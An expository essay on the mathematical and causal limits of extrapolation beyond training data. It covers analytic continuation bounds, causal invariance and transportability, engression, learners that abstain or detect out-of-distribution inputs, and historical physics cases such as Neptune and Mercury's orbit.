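Testing on held-back data from California showed almost no sign of the drop in Texas. The models with more columns also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theorem but does not test it, because Aaronson and colleagues measured the shift in each column separately and do not know which features determine income.

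The amount of data a learner needs depends on the shift in the relevant features, and the data may not reveal which features those are. Suppose a model learns from experiments in fresh water to predict which objects float. The objects' density explains every result, so a sparse rule ignores their colour and the saltiness of the water. The rule will work for objects of any new colour, but in the sea it will wrongly predict that an object slightly denser than fresh water sinks. If every object in the experiments was red, neither colour nor saltiness varied, so the training data could not show that saltiness matters and colour does not.

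## How far can a smooth function be predicted past its data?

The rule for floating objects fails at sea because results from fresh water don't constrain what happens in salt water. But if a mathematical function is smooth enough, its exact values on one short interval determine its values far outside it. Real measurements contain errors, and mathematicians have calculated how quickly those errors grow beyond the data. Their result is numerical and holds for every method of prediction, so it is the clearest candidate for a law of extrapolation.

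A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, a sum of powers whose coefficients come from the function's value, slope, curvature and higher derivatives at that point. For example, 1/(1 + *x*²) is a smooth hump that peaks at *x* = 0, and its Taylor series there is 1 − *x*² + *x*⁴ − *x*⁶ and so on. At *x* = 0.5, the sum approaches the correct value, 0.8, as terms are added. At *x* = 1.1, each term is larger in size than the last, so the sum doesn't converge, even though the function is still smooth there.

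The reason lies in the complex numbers, which include a number *i* whose square is −1. They form a plane, with the ordinary numbers along a horizontal line, *i* one unit above zero and −*i* one unit below. At *i* and −*i*, 1 + *x*² is zero, so 1/(1 + *x*²) becomes infinite. These points are called singularities, and a graph of the function for ordinary numbers shows no sign of them. A Taylor series works only inside the circle, centered on the point it is built around, that reaches the nearest singularity. This one is built around zero, so it works only up to a distance of 1.

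When the data cover the interval from −1 to 1 instead of a single point, an ellipse replaces the circle. This Bernstein ellipse has its foci at −1 and 1, and its size ρ is half its width plus half its height. For 1/(1 + *x*²), the ellipse can grow until it touches *i* and −*i*. Half its height is then 1 and half its width is √2, so ρ is about 2.41 and the ellipse crosses the ordinary number line at about ±1.41.

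### From six digits to none

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, calculated the best possible accuracy between the edge of the data and the edge of the ellipse. They assume that the function's size stays below a known limit inside the ellipse, and that each measurement is wrong by at most ε. If that limit is 1 and there are enough evenly spaced measurements, the best achievable error at a point *x* beyond the data is roughly

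ε^α(*x*), where α(*x*) = 1 − log(*x* + √(*x*² − 1)) / log ρ.

At the edge of the data, α is 1, so the error is about the same as the measurement error. The value of α falls to 0 where the ellipse crosses the number line. When α is 0.5, the prediction has half as many correct digits as the measurements.

The table applies the formula to 1/(1 + *x*²), with measurements accurate to one part in a million and constants left out.

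| *x* | α | Error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.41 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

At *x* = 1.4 the possible error is more than twice the true value. The table leaves out a factor in the full formula that rises from about 3 at *x* = 1.1 to about 70 at 1.4, so the prediction becomes useless at a somewhat smaller *x* than the table shows. If the interval from −1 to 1 represented water temperatures from 25 to 95 °C, *x* = 1.4 would be only 14 degrees outside the measured range.

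More accurate measurements improve predictions near the data but hardly help near the limit. If measurement errors were about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, the prediction error at 1.1 would drop from 0.001 to about 0.00000002, but the error at 1.4 would drop only from 0.80 to 0.56.

Demanet and Townsend achieve this accuracy by fitting a polynomial of carefully chosen degree. A higher degree can follow the function more closely, but it also magnifies measurement errors outside the data. The best degree is roughly log(1/ε)/log ρ, which is 15 in the example. They build the fit from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the data interval and grow rapidly outside it. The degree-15 Chebyshev polynomial reaches about 5,700 at *x* = 1.2 and about 220,000 at *x* = 1.4.

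About a thousand measurements are enough to fit it. Taking more doesn't improve the guarantee if the measurements can all be wrong in a coordinated way, as with a badly calibrated instrument. If the errors are random and independent, more measurements do help, because the fit partly averages the errors out. By the same formula, halving the prediction error would then take about 16 times as many measurements at *x* = 1.1, and about 10³⁷ times as many at *x* = 1.4.

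### Why no method can do better

The Chebyshev polynomials also show why a cleverer method would not help. One millionth of the 15th polynomial never exceeds one millionth on the data interval and stays below 0.3 inside the ellipse, but it is about 0.22 at *x* = 1.4.

Measurements accurate to one part in a million therefore can't distinguish 1/(1 + *x*²) from 1/(1 + *x*²) plus this small polynomial. At 1.4 the first function is 0.34 and the second is 0.56. A method given the same measurements for both functions makes the same prediction, so it is wrong by at least 0.11 for one of them. Demanet and Townsend strengthen this example by adding up infinitely many Chebyshev polynomials. The unavoidable error in their version grows at the same rate as the error of their own method. The proof covers any procedure, linear or nonlinear, including neural networks.

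Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2018), in *Analytic continuation in an annulus and in a Bernstein ellipse*, found the same exponent by a different method and extended the result to every point inside the ellipse. They believe that a power of ε is a general feature of analytic continuation, which means extending an analytic function beyond the region where its values are known.

The shape of the region determines the exponent. *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2019) considers a function that is analytic in the whole upper half of the complex plane, with data again covering the interval from −1 to 1. The exponent is the angle the interval spans as seen from the point of prediction, divided by 180 degrees. From one unit above the middle of the interval, the angle is 90 degrees, and the prediction has half as many accurate digits as the data.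 From ten units above, the angle is about 11 degrees, and the prediction has only 6 percent as many.

### Disks and strips

All of these results need a limit on the function's size. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that without one, approximate data don't constrain the function's value at any point outside them, even if the function is analytic everywhere. For example, one millionth of the 30th Chebyshev polynomial is too small to detect in the data, but it is about 64 at *x* = 1.2, and polynomials of higher degree can be arbitrarily large there. A limit of 1 inside the ellipse rules out this example, because the polynomial exceeds 100,000 in parts of the ellipse.

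When a function's size is limited, the loss of accuracy depends on where the limit holds. Trefethen first considers a function that is known to a certain number of digits on a disk of radius 1 and whose size stays below 1 on a larger disk. The number of correct digits falls in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the centre. If the larger disk has a radius of 100 and the data have 12 correct digits, 6 remain at a distance of 10, 3 at about 32, and none at 100.

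He then considers a long strip that extends one unit to either side of its centre line, with data only at one end. The number of correct digits now falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units along the strip. Data with 16 correct digits give about two digits at 1.47 units and a fifth of a digit at 3 units. At 2π units (about 6.3), the number has fallen by a factor of about 15,000, so getting 3 correct digits there requires about 45,000 at the start. The textbook method, which moves from one Taylor series to the next in small steps, divides the number of digits by about 26 million over the same distance.

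The difference comes from where each assumption allows singularities. The disk keeps them far away in every direction, while the strip allows them just outside its edges along its whole length, so the function can keep changing in ways that the data at the end barely reveal. Predicting a quantity over time, knowing only that it never changes too abruptly, is more like the strip case.

### Getting past a singularity

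Trefethen also warns that the strip is too pessimistic for many practical problems, in which a function has only a few singularities. In *Applications of AAA rational approximation*, Nakatsukasa and Trefethen (2025) fit such functions with a quotient of two polynomials. A quotient becomes infinite where its denominator is zero, so it can imitate a singularity. They tested this on the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, using data from −1 to 1. A polynomial of degree 30 had no accuracy beyond the nearest singularity, while a quotient of degree 7 stayed accurate well past it.

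The function 1/(1 + *x*²) is a quotient of polynomials, so a method that looks for simple quotients could recover the formula and predict accurately at 1.4, or even at 100. Demanet and Townsend's law still holds, because it concerns the worst function that fits the assumptions. If the small Chebyshev polynomial were added to the function, the same method would make the same prediction and be wrong. A preference for simple quotients is an inductive bias that works well for many functions that occur in practice.

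Nobody has a full theory of how far this approach can predict. Nakatsukasa and Trefethen report a rule of thumb for functions that oscillate. A fit accurate to 13 digits tends to remain good for about one wavelength past the data, a fit accurate to 26 digits for about two, and a fit accurate to 39 digits for about three. Accuracy falls much more slowly than in the strip, but the rule is an observation from examples. The mathematician Alex Cohen proved that one proposed route to a theorem could not work. Quotients can also contain stray singularities in seemingly arbitrary places, so even a very good fit gives no guarantee at any particular point.

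### Many variables

The examples so far have a single input, but Adcock and colleagues study functions of many or even infinitely many inputs. They prove that the error can shrink to zero over large shifts if the function depends less and less on later inputs. Every input may still have some effect, unlike in Aaronson and colleagues' sparse rules, which ignore irrelevant features completely.

In training, each input ranges from −1 to 1. At test time, input number *i* may range from −ω*ᵢ* to ω*ᵢ*. Each input has its own Bernstein ellipse in the complex plane, which can be stretched along the number line, and a weight *bᵢ* for each unit of stretch. The function must stay analytic, and no larger than 1, for every combination of stretches whose weighted sum is at most *B*. A small *bᵢ* means that the function is very smooth in that input, so its ellipse can stretch a long way while adding little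 to the sum.

The theorem also involves a number *p* between 0 and 1, which sets the speed of learning. For each input, let

*rᵢ* = (ω*ᵢ* + √(ω*ᵢ*² − 1))^(2/*p* − 1).

This number is 1 when the input's range stays the same and grows as the range widens. There are two conditions.

- The sum of *bᵢ*(*rᵢ* − 1) over all inputs must be less than *B*.
- The products *bᵢrᵢ* must shrink fast enough for the sum of their *p*-th powers to be finite. If they don't shrink steadily, a slightly stricter version applies.

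With high probability, the largest error in the wider range then shrinks like *m* to the power 1 − 1/*p*, where *m* is the number of training examples. This rate leaves out logarithmic factors and a separate term for measurement errors.

Suppose every input ranges 10 percent further at test time than in training. If the *bᵢ* add up to less than 0.70 × *B* and shrink fast enough, *p* can be 2/3, and the error shrinks like 1/√*m*. If they add up to less than 0.36 × *B* and shrink faster still, *p* can be 1/2, and the error shrinks like 1/*m*. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a faster rate for such functions, even without a shift. The error still shrinks with infinitely many inputs, even though the usual distance between the training and test distributions is then infinite.

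The ranges of later inputs can widen without limit if their penalties fall quickly enough. The theorem also covers operators, which turn one function into another, such as the map from a rock's permeability to the pressure of the fluid flowing through it.

### A blessing with conditions

Adcock and colleagues call their result a "blessing of high dimensionality", but it arises partly because functions of many variables are already slow to learn. With one input and exact data, the error inside the training range falls exponentially as the degree of the polynomial rises. Keeping an extrapolation stable against measurement errors slows this to a power law. With infinitely many inputs, the error follows a power law even inside the training range, so extrapolation causes less of a slowdown.

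The theorem is also consistent with the limit on accuracy in one dimension. If every measurement is accurate to within one part in a million, Adcock and colleagues can guarantee an error of about one in ten thousand when *p* is 1/2, and one in a thousand when it is 2/3, again leaving out constants. These errors are fractional powers of the measurement error, as in Demanet and Townsend's law. Adcock and colleagues suspect that a better method or a sharper analysis could improve these guarantees.

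Their experiments extrapolated further than the theory guaranteed. In one, they fitted polynomials to a function of 32 inputs whose nearest singularity was at a distance of 3. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for test ranges up to 1.34 times as wide as the training range, but the error kept shrinking at 1.8 times. In another, later inputs had wider test ranges, up to 16 times the training range for the last input, whose singularity was more than 2,000 units away. The error shrank there too.

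They also trained ordinary neural networks on standard formulas for an electrical circuit and a piston. For the circuit, the error shrank like *m*^−0.40 inside the training range and like *m*^−0.19 when the range was 1.3 times as wide. Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as much data inside the training range and 38 times as much over the wider one. For the piston, the error shrank like *m*^−0.44 inside the training range and like *m*^−0.21 at 1.4 times the range. The nearest singularities for these formulas lie at 1.40 and 1.50, so both tests stayed within the limit that applies in one dimension.

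In a harder test, the networks trained on fluid flow through rock whose permeability varied smoothly, then predicted the flow through rock made of blocks with sharp edges. More training data still reduced the error, though slowly.

The theorem uses either polynomials that are impractical to fit or specially constructed networks, and both depend on knowing how far the test range extends. The experiments used standard types of networks without using this information, and nobody has yet proved why these networks did so well.

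### Smoothness that data cannot show

Using any of these bounds requires knowing how smooth the function is beyond the data. We can find the singularities of 1/(1 + *x*²) from its formula, but a scientist with only a table of measurements has no formula.

Suppose the true function is 1/(1 + *x*²) + 10⁻⁸/(1.1 − *x*). On the data interval, the extra term is at most one ten-millionth, so measurements accurate to one part in a million can't detect it. But the function becomes infinite at *x* = 1.1, where the table above gives an error of 0.001. This doesn't contradict the law, which assumes that the function's size stays limited inside the larger ellipse, but the scientist couldn't tell from the measurements that this assumption is false.

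A similar problem arises even within the range of the data, and for weaker kinds of smoothness. Some statistical methods adapt to a function, so that their error shrinks almost as quickly as that of a method designed for that function's smoothness. But a 1997 theorem by the statistician Mark Low shows that no error band can adapt in the same way, narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones, and still be reliable for all of them.

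*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) explains that a function can be "deceptive", looking smoother in the data than it really is. Statisticians can get reliable confidence bands by excluding deceptive functions, but excluding them is another assumption about the function. Even when a method has successfully adapted to the function's smoothness, knowledge of that smoothness is "still not accessible for the statistician" (*On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, 2012). A model can therefore predict well even when no one can tell from the data how far to trust it.

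The assumption can instead come from theory. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many heat and diffusion equations depend analytically on the quantities in those equations, which is one reason Adcock and colleagues chose this kind of function. Anyone relying on such a proof still has to trust that the equation holds in the new conditions.

The response of materials to light is another example. A material can't respond to an electric field before the field arrives. This implies that its permittivity, which measures its response at each frequency, is analytic in half of the complex plane. Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2020), in *On feasibility of extrapolation of the complex electromagnetic permittivity function*, calculated how much two such functions can differ at a new frequency if both fit the same measurements. Their numerical results suggest that precision again falls as a power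 law with distance from the measured band. So measurement errors limit how far a prediction can reach even when the smoothness follows from causality.

We can also use theory to predict where smoothness will fail, as it does at a phase transition such as freezing. Harley and Christandl (2026) explain in *Analogue quantum simulation with polylogarithmic interaction strengths* that singularities approach the real number line as the system grows and block extrapolation past the transition.

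## What do causal knowledge, experiments and abstention add?

The bounds for smooth functions assume that the same function applies inside and outside the data. When conditions change, some relationships often break while others hold, and causal knowledge can help predict which will hold.

Suppose we want to predict a room's temperature from two inputs, the heating and the reading on a cheap thermometer. The heating affects the temperature, which affects the reading. We measure all three in degrees above or below their averages. The temperature equals the heating plus other influences, such as sunshine, and the reading equals the temperature plus a measurement error. The heating, the other influences combined, and the measurement error each have a variance of 1.

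The best prediction from both inputs is halfway between them. Suppose someone then moves the thermometer to another building, where its readings vary as much as before but are unrelated to the room, or holds it near a stove, so that it always reads ten degrees above its average. The table gives the mean squared error in each case.

| Prediction | Thermometer in the room | In another building | Near a stove |
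|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Halfway between heating and reading | 0.5 | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| Two thirds of the reading | 0.7 | 3.3 | 46.4 |

When the thermometer is in another building, the rule that uses both inputs does no better than always guessing the average temperature. The rule that uses only the heating predicts as well as before, because moving the thermometer doesn't change how the heating warms the room. A preference for fewer features, as in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, would not have helped, because the thermometer was the best single input in the original data.

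Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) analyse models with this structure in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. Predicting from the causes alone gives the smallest worst-case error if outside interference with the inputs can be arbitrarily strong, but a compromise that gives some weight to other inputs can do better if the interference is limited. For example, if the thermometer stays in the room but may read up to one degree too high or too low, a rule that gives it a third of the weight has a worst-case error of 0.67, compared with 1 for the heating alone. But if the thermometer is five degrees off, the rule's error rises to 3.3, so anyone who uses such a rule has to know in advance how large the change could be.

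### Finding causes by comparing environments

The example assumes we know which input is the cause. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) showed how to find causes from data collected in several environments. The relationship between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes. The method therefore tries every set of inputs, keeps the sets whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all environments, and reports only the inputs that belong to every set it kept.

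Suppose the heating is three degrees higher on average in a second month, and nothing else has changed.

- With no inputs, the prediction has to change, because the average room temperature has risen by three degrees.
- With the reading alone, the best prediction changes from two thirds of the reading to two thirds of the reading plus one degree.
- With the heating alone, the best prediction and its error stay the same.
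- With both inputs, they also stay the same.

The method keeps the last two sets. Only the heating belongs to both, so the method reports it as a cause.

If the only difference in the second month is that the thermometer has moved, the room temperature has the same distribution in both months. The method then keeps both the empty set and the set containing only the heating, and since these share no input, it reports no causes. Reporting only the inputs shared by every set it keeps allows Peters and colleagues to limit the probability of naming a false cause without knowing what changed between the environments.

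Researchers applied the idea to experiments in which biologists had switched off individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

The guarantee requires that no change between environments acts directly on the outcome, as opening a window would in the room. The basic version also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. Passing the test shows only that an input's relationship to the outcome is stable in the environments compared. For example, a hundred laboratories measuring warm water would all find the same effect of temperature on density, but none would observe freezing.

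### From Los Angeles to New York

Statisticians face a similar problem when they apply the results of a medical trial to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average.

If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the answer is a weighted average, with New York's age groups as the weights:

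*P**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P**(*z*).

Here *z* is the age group, the star marks New York, and do(*x*) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Suppose the treatment cures 60 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are young, the cure rate there is 51 percent. If 40 percent of New Yorkers are young, the formula predicts a cure rate of 42 percent in New York.

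Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and these skills differ between the two cities. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the difference doesn't change the treatment's effect, and 51 percent is still right. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, 51 percent is wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same data are compatible with both explanations, so no statistical analysis of the data can show which is correct.

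They draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. They then use three rules of algebra to look for a formula that gives the effect in New York from the Los Angeles trial and ordinary observations from New York. For average effects like this one, the test is complete, which means that if the rules produce no formula, none exists without further assumptions. If every mechanism might differ, the Los Angeles trial is useless for New York.

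This is closer to a law than most of the earlier results, because it gives a definite yes or no for any diagram. But the diagram has to come from outside the data, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing it requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram of one population.

Causal direction also determines whether unlabelled data from the new setting are useful. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) shows that they don't help when the inputs cause the outcome. For example, a list of heating levels from another building doesn't show how its rooms respond to heating. Unlabelled data do help when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In the models that Wu and colleagues study, the excess error then typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of unlabelled cases.

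### Noise that reaches past the data

The formula for New York needs a cure rate for every age group in the city. If the trial had no patients over 80, their cure rate is missing, and causal knowledge alone cannot supply it. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for nonlinear functions in general. For any prediction rule and any size of error, there is a model that fits the training data perfectly and under which the rule's error is at least that large. This holds even if the causal function is certain to be continuous and the data determine it exactly within the observed range.

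A limit on the function's slope is enough for a weak guarantee. If the slope is at most *K* and the farthest test point lies a distance δ from the data, the excess squared error is at most 4δ²*K*², provided that the intervention also breaks any hidden link between the input and the outcome. For example, if the density of liquid water changes by at most 0.001 grams per millilitre per degree, a prediction at 4 °C, 21 degrees below the coldest measurement, could be off by about 0.04 grams per millilitre. The density jumps at the freezing point, so no limit on the slope holds there.

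Random variation can extend the range of the data. In a trial of pills of up to 10 milligrams, for example, the amount that patients absorb might vary by up to 3 milligrams either way. Some patients given the largest pill would then absorb 13 milligrams, so the data would include responses to doses above the largest one prescribed.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023) turned this idea into a method called engression. Statisticians usually assume that the outcome is *g*(*X*) + noise, where *g* is an unknown function and *X* is the input. Engression instead assumes that the noise is added to the input, so the outcome is *g*(*X* + noise). It also assumes that *g* always rises or always falls near the edge of the data.

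Let the true response be the square of the absorbed dose. The method can then recover it in three steps.

1. At a prescribed dose of 5, the median response is 25 and one patient in ten has a response above 49.
2. The median response is 49 at a prescribed dose of 7, so one patient in ten must absorb at least 2 milligrams more than prescribed.
3. At a prescribed dose of 10, one patient in ten has a response above 144, so 144 must be the response to an absorbed dose of 12.

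Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data this kind of reasoning determines *g* up to the largest input plus the largest noise, which is 13 milligrams here, so more noise extends the range. Fitting only the average response would discard this information, which comes from the whole spread of responses at each dose. The result is consistent with the data processing inequality because the information was already in the data.

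In a test on air pollution, neural networks were trained on the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings and then used to predict nitrogen oxides at higher ones. Networks trained in the usual way gave widely scattered predictions beyond the training data. The same networks trained with engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond it, then drifted moderately.

If the noise actually enters after the function, the outcomes contain no information about *g* outside the range of the training data. In the quadratic case that Shen and Meinshausen analyse, with measurements at only two inputs, engression fits a straight line through them. That line is wrong, but it is a single, modest answer, while ordinary regression allows arbitrarily large errors.

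Šola and colleagues (2026) built on engression to predict the effects of combined inputs from data on single inputs. They trained their method on 11,856 measurements of single cancer drugs and tested it on 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. Its squared error, in units of the variance of the single-drug data, was 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression and 1.68 for a neural network that adds up the effects of the drugs. On a second, larger collection, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. These results suggest that the assumed form of interaction is useful for some collections and not for others.

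### What robust agents must know

These methods use causal assumptions to make a model robust. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a model can't be robust to a wide enough range of changes without causal knowledge, even if it has some other inductive bias.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. The agent knows what has changed in its environment but cannot retrain. The changes are interventions on single variables, such as forcing the air pressure down or fixing a barometer's needle at "low", and random mixtures of these. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, an observer can work out from its decisions alone which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that affects the agent's payoff, directly or indirectly.

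The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose taking the umbrella is worth +1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it is worth 0. The observer forces the pressure down and, with probability *q*, also forces the weather to be dry. If the agent stops taking the umbrella when *q* passes 0.375, low pressure must cause rain with a probability of 80 percent, the only value that makes the two choices equally good at that point. Repeating this with the barometer's needle would show that moving the needle doesn't affect the rain.

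A nearly optimal agent gives an approximate causal model, and when the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to that shortfall. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after all these changes.

The theorem also implies that, without experiments or further assumptions, no learner can be sure of coping with interventions on two correlated variables, because data on them generally don't show which causes the other.

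But the theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent is robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, which is true of forecasts but not of driving. Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove this assumption, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many different goals over several steps. The theorem also doesn't cover adding a new variable, such as salt in water, because interventions only change variables that are already in the model.

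Experiments with AI systems have had mixed results on how much causal structure helps. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph on the same data. The graph reduced out-of-distribution error when the models could observe only part of the environment, but made no difference when they could observe all of it. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested learned models that predict the results of actions, and found that most led to much worse plans after even mild changes in a scene's appearance. Those models either lacked an accurate causal model or failed to use it.

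### Permission to abstain

A model that cannot predict well in new conditions would still be useful if it declined to answer there. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can do this for any test distribution if the true rule stays the same and belongs to a known hypothesis class, and if the learner sees the unlabeled test inputs before it answers.

Suppose the task is to predict whether water is liquid at a given temperature, and the hypothesis class contains every rule that classifies water as liquid within some interval and not liquid outside it. In every training example, the water is liquid and between 25 and 95 °C. The method first picks a rule that fits, such as "liquid from 25 to 95". It then looks for another rule that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs, such as "liquid from −50 to 95". It abstains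 on the test inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining ones until it finds no such rule.

The method would therefore abstain on a large group of test cases at −5 °C, where the water is ice. It would also abstain at 4 °C, where "liquid" would have been right. Abstaining avoids errors but adds no knowledge.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate on test cases plus the rate of abstaining on cases from the training distribution is at most √(*d*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *d* is the VC dimension, and *n* is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs. No method can do much better when the training and test distributions may differ. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so 20,000 training examples and 20,000 test inputs give a bound of about 1 percent. If the two distributions were the same, 20,000 training examples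 would give an error of about 0.01 percent.

The learner may abstain much more often on test cases than on cases from the training distribution. The increase is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the distributions don't overlap, that distance is one, so the learner may abstain on every test case. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that seeing the test inputs is provably necessary. Almost every learned rule is wrong somewhere, and a test distribution could consist entirely of cases the rule gets wrong. Seeing the test inputs helps because one such case looks ordinary, while a thousand close together are suspicious.

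The guarantee fails if the rule changes. If someone replaces the water with alcohol, which boils at 78 °C, the learner will still answer "liquid" at 85 °C instead of abstaining.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Adam Klivans and colleagues proposed a different kind of learner, which tests all the new inputs together and then either certifies that its error on them will be low or refuses to give any answers. The test must nearly always pass when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which prevents the learner from always refusing. They found fast algorithms for several standard hypothesis classes, but the algorithms need training inputs with a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve.

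Many practical detectors have access only to training data and must judge each new input separately. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs this way in general, although it is possible in some restricted settings. One obstacle is that inputs from outside the training distribution can resemble those from within it.

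For example, suppose the training temperatures are spread evenly between 25 and 95 °C, and half the test cases come from another source whose temperatures all fall within one ten-degree band of that range. A detector designed for the right band would misidentify the source of only 7 percent of test cases. But the training data don't show which of the seven bands is the right one, and any detector built from them is wrong 50 percent of the time on average across the seven. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, applied to detecting novelty instead of predicting outcomes.

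### A new measurement

An experiment removes the need to extrapolate to the conditions it tests. Holding the thermometer near a stove for a minute shows that raising its reading doesn't heat the room, which years of passive records might not settle. If the factory pairs its coins at random, the player learns more about coin B from one flip of it than from any number of flips of coin A.

An experiment can also replace a single assumption in an argument. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a drug that acts partly by changing something easy to measure, such as cholesterol. Suppose the drug affects cholesterol differently in New York than in Los Angeles, but its effect on heart disease at a given cholesterol level is the same in both cities. Researchers can then predict heart disease in New York by combining a long trial in Los Angeles with a short trial in New York that measures only cholesterol.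 Without the short trial, they would have to assume that no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug.

How far we can generalize from a new measurement still depends on assumptions. If we assume the slope limit for liquid water, a measurement at 5 °C reduces the possible error at 4 °C from about 0.04 grams per millilitre to 0.002. It does not limit the possible error for ice, because the slope limit fails at the freezing point. A single measurement at −5 °C is enough to find the density of ice at that temperature, even without a theory of why water freezes.

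## Why do some physical theories predict far beyond their evidence?

Astronomers can't experiment on planets, so they have to rely on theory where they have no measurements. In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to predict Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found it in 1846 close to where he had calculated. He used the same reasoning to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit from irregularities in Mercury's motion, but no such planet exists.

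By the 1840s, Uranus was more than a minute of arc away from where Newton's theory put it. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the theory was right and an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter in Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position.

Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets explains only 532. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet, later named Vulcan, caused the rest. A country doctor reported seeing it cross the Sun, but astronomers searched for decades without confirming that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity produces the extra 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

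One difference between the cases is that the data on Uranus were more informative than the data on Mercury. Uranus ran ahead of its predicted position until about 1822 and then fell behind, as it would if it were catching up with another planet and then passing it. This pattern narrowed down where in the sky the other planet could be. Mercury's orbit turned at a steady rate, which is a single number that could be explained by many combinations of mass and distance for an unseen planet, or by a change in the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would turn the orbit by the right amount if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The more informative data made the Neptune prediction more precise, but they did not show that Newton's theory still held.

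The other difference is how fast the planets move. Newton's theory is an approximation whose relative error is roughly the square of the ratio of a planet's speed to the speed of light. Mercury moves at 47 kilometres per second, so the error is about 2.5 parts in 100 million. In a century, Mercury circles the Sun 415 times and travels through 538 million arcseconds, so the theory could be wrong by about 13 arcseconds. The true figure is three times larger, which is normal for an estimate that leaves out constants. For Uranus, the same estimate gives less than a thousandth of an arcsecond per century, far too little to explain the discrepancy in its orbit.

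An astronomer with this formula would have trusted Newton's theory for Uranus and doubted it for Mercury. Physicists had measured the speed of light by 1859, but it does not appear in Newton's equations, and nobody had a good reason to think it mattered for orbits.

### Symmetry, scale and universality

A symmetry is a change that makes no difference to the laws, such as moving an experiment to another place. Le Verrier had no measurements from beyond Uranus, but he didn't need any if gravity works the same way everywhere.

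Symmetry also limits what an equation can contain. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of particles that spread by random motion, like ink in water. If the rules are the same at every place and time, the equation for slow spreading needs only the rates at which particles appear, drift and diffuse. If left and right are also equivalent, there is no drift, and if particles never appear or disappear, only the diffusion rate remains.

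But assuming a symmetry is also extrapolation. Until 1956 most physicists believed that the laws of nature would be the same in a mirror, because this had held for gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force. Chien-Shiung Wu then tested mirror symmetry for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Her team found that cobalt nuclei emit electrons mostly in one direction relative to their spin, which the symmetry forbids.

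Some theories also predict far beyond their evidence because small-scale details often have little effect on large-scale behavior. Machta and colleagues simulated particles on a line. At each step, a particle stays put or hops up to three places either way, with a separate probability for each of the seven options. The particles' positions reveal all seven probabilities equally well after one step, but after many steps they mostly reveal the overall drift and diffusion. Similarly, a diffusion measurement doesn't reveal the shape of a water molecule, but we can predict diffusion without knowing that shape.

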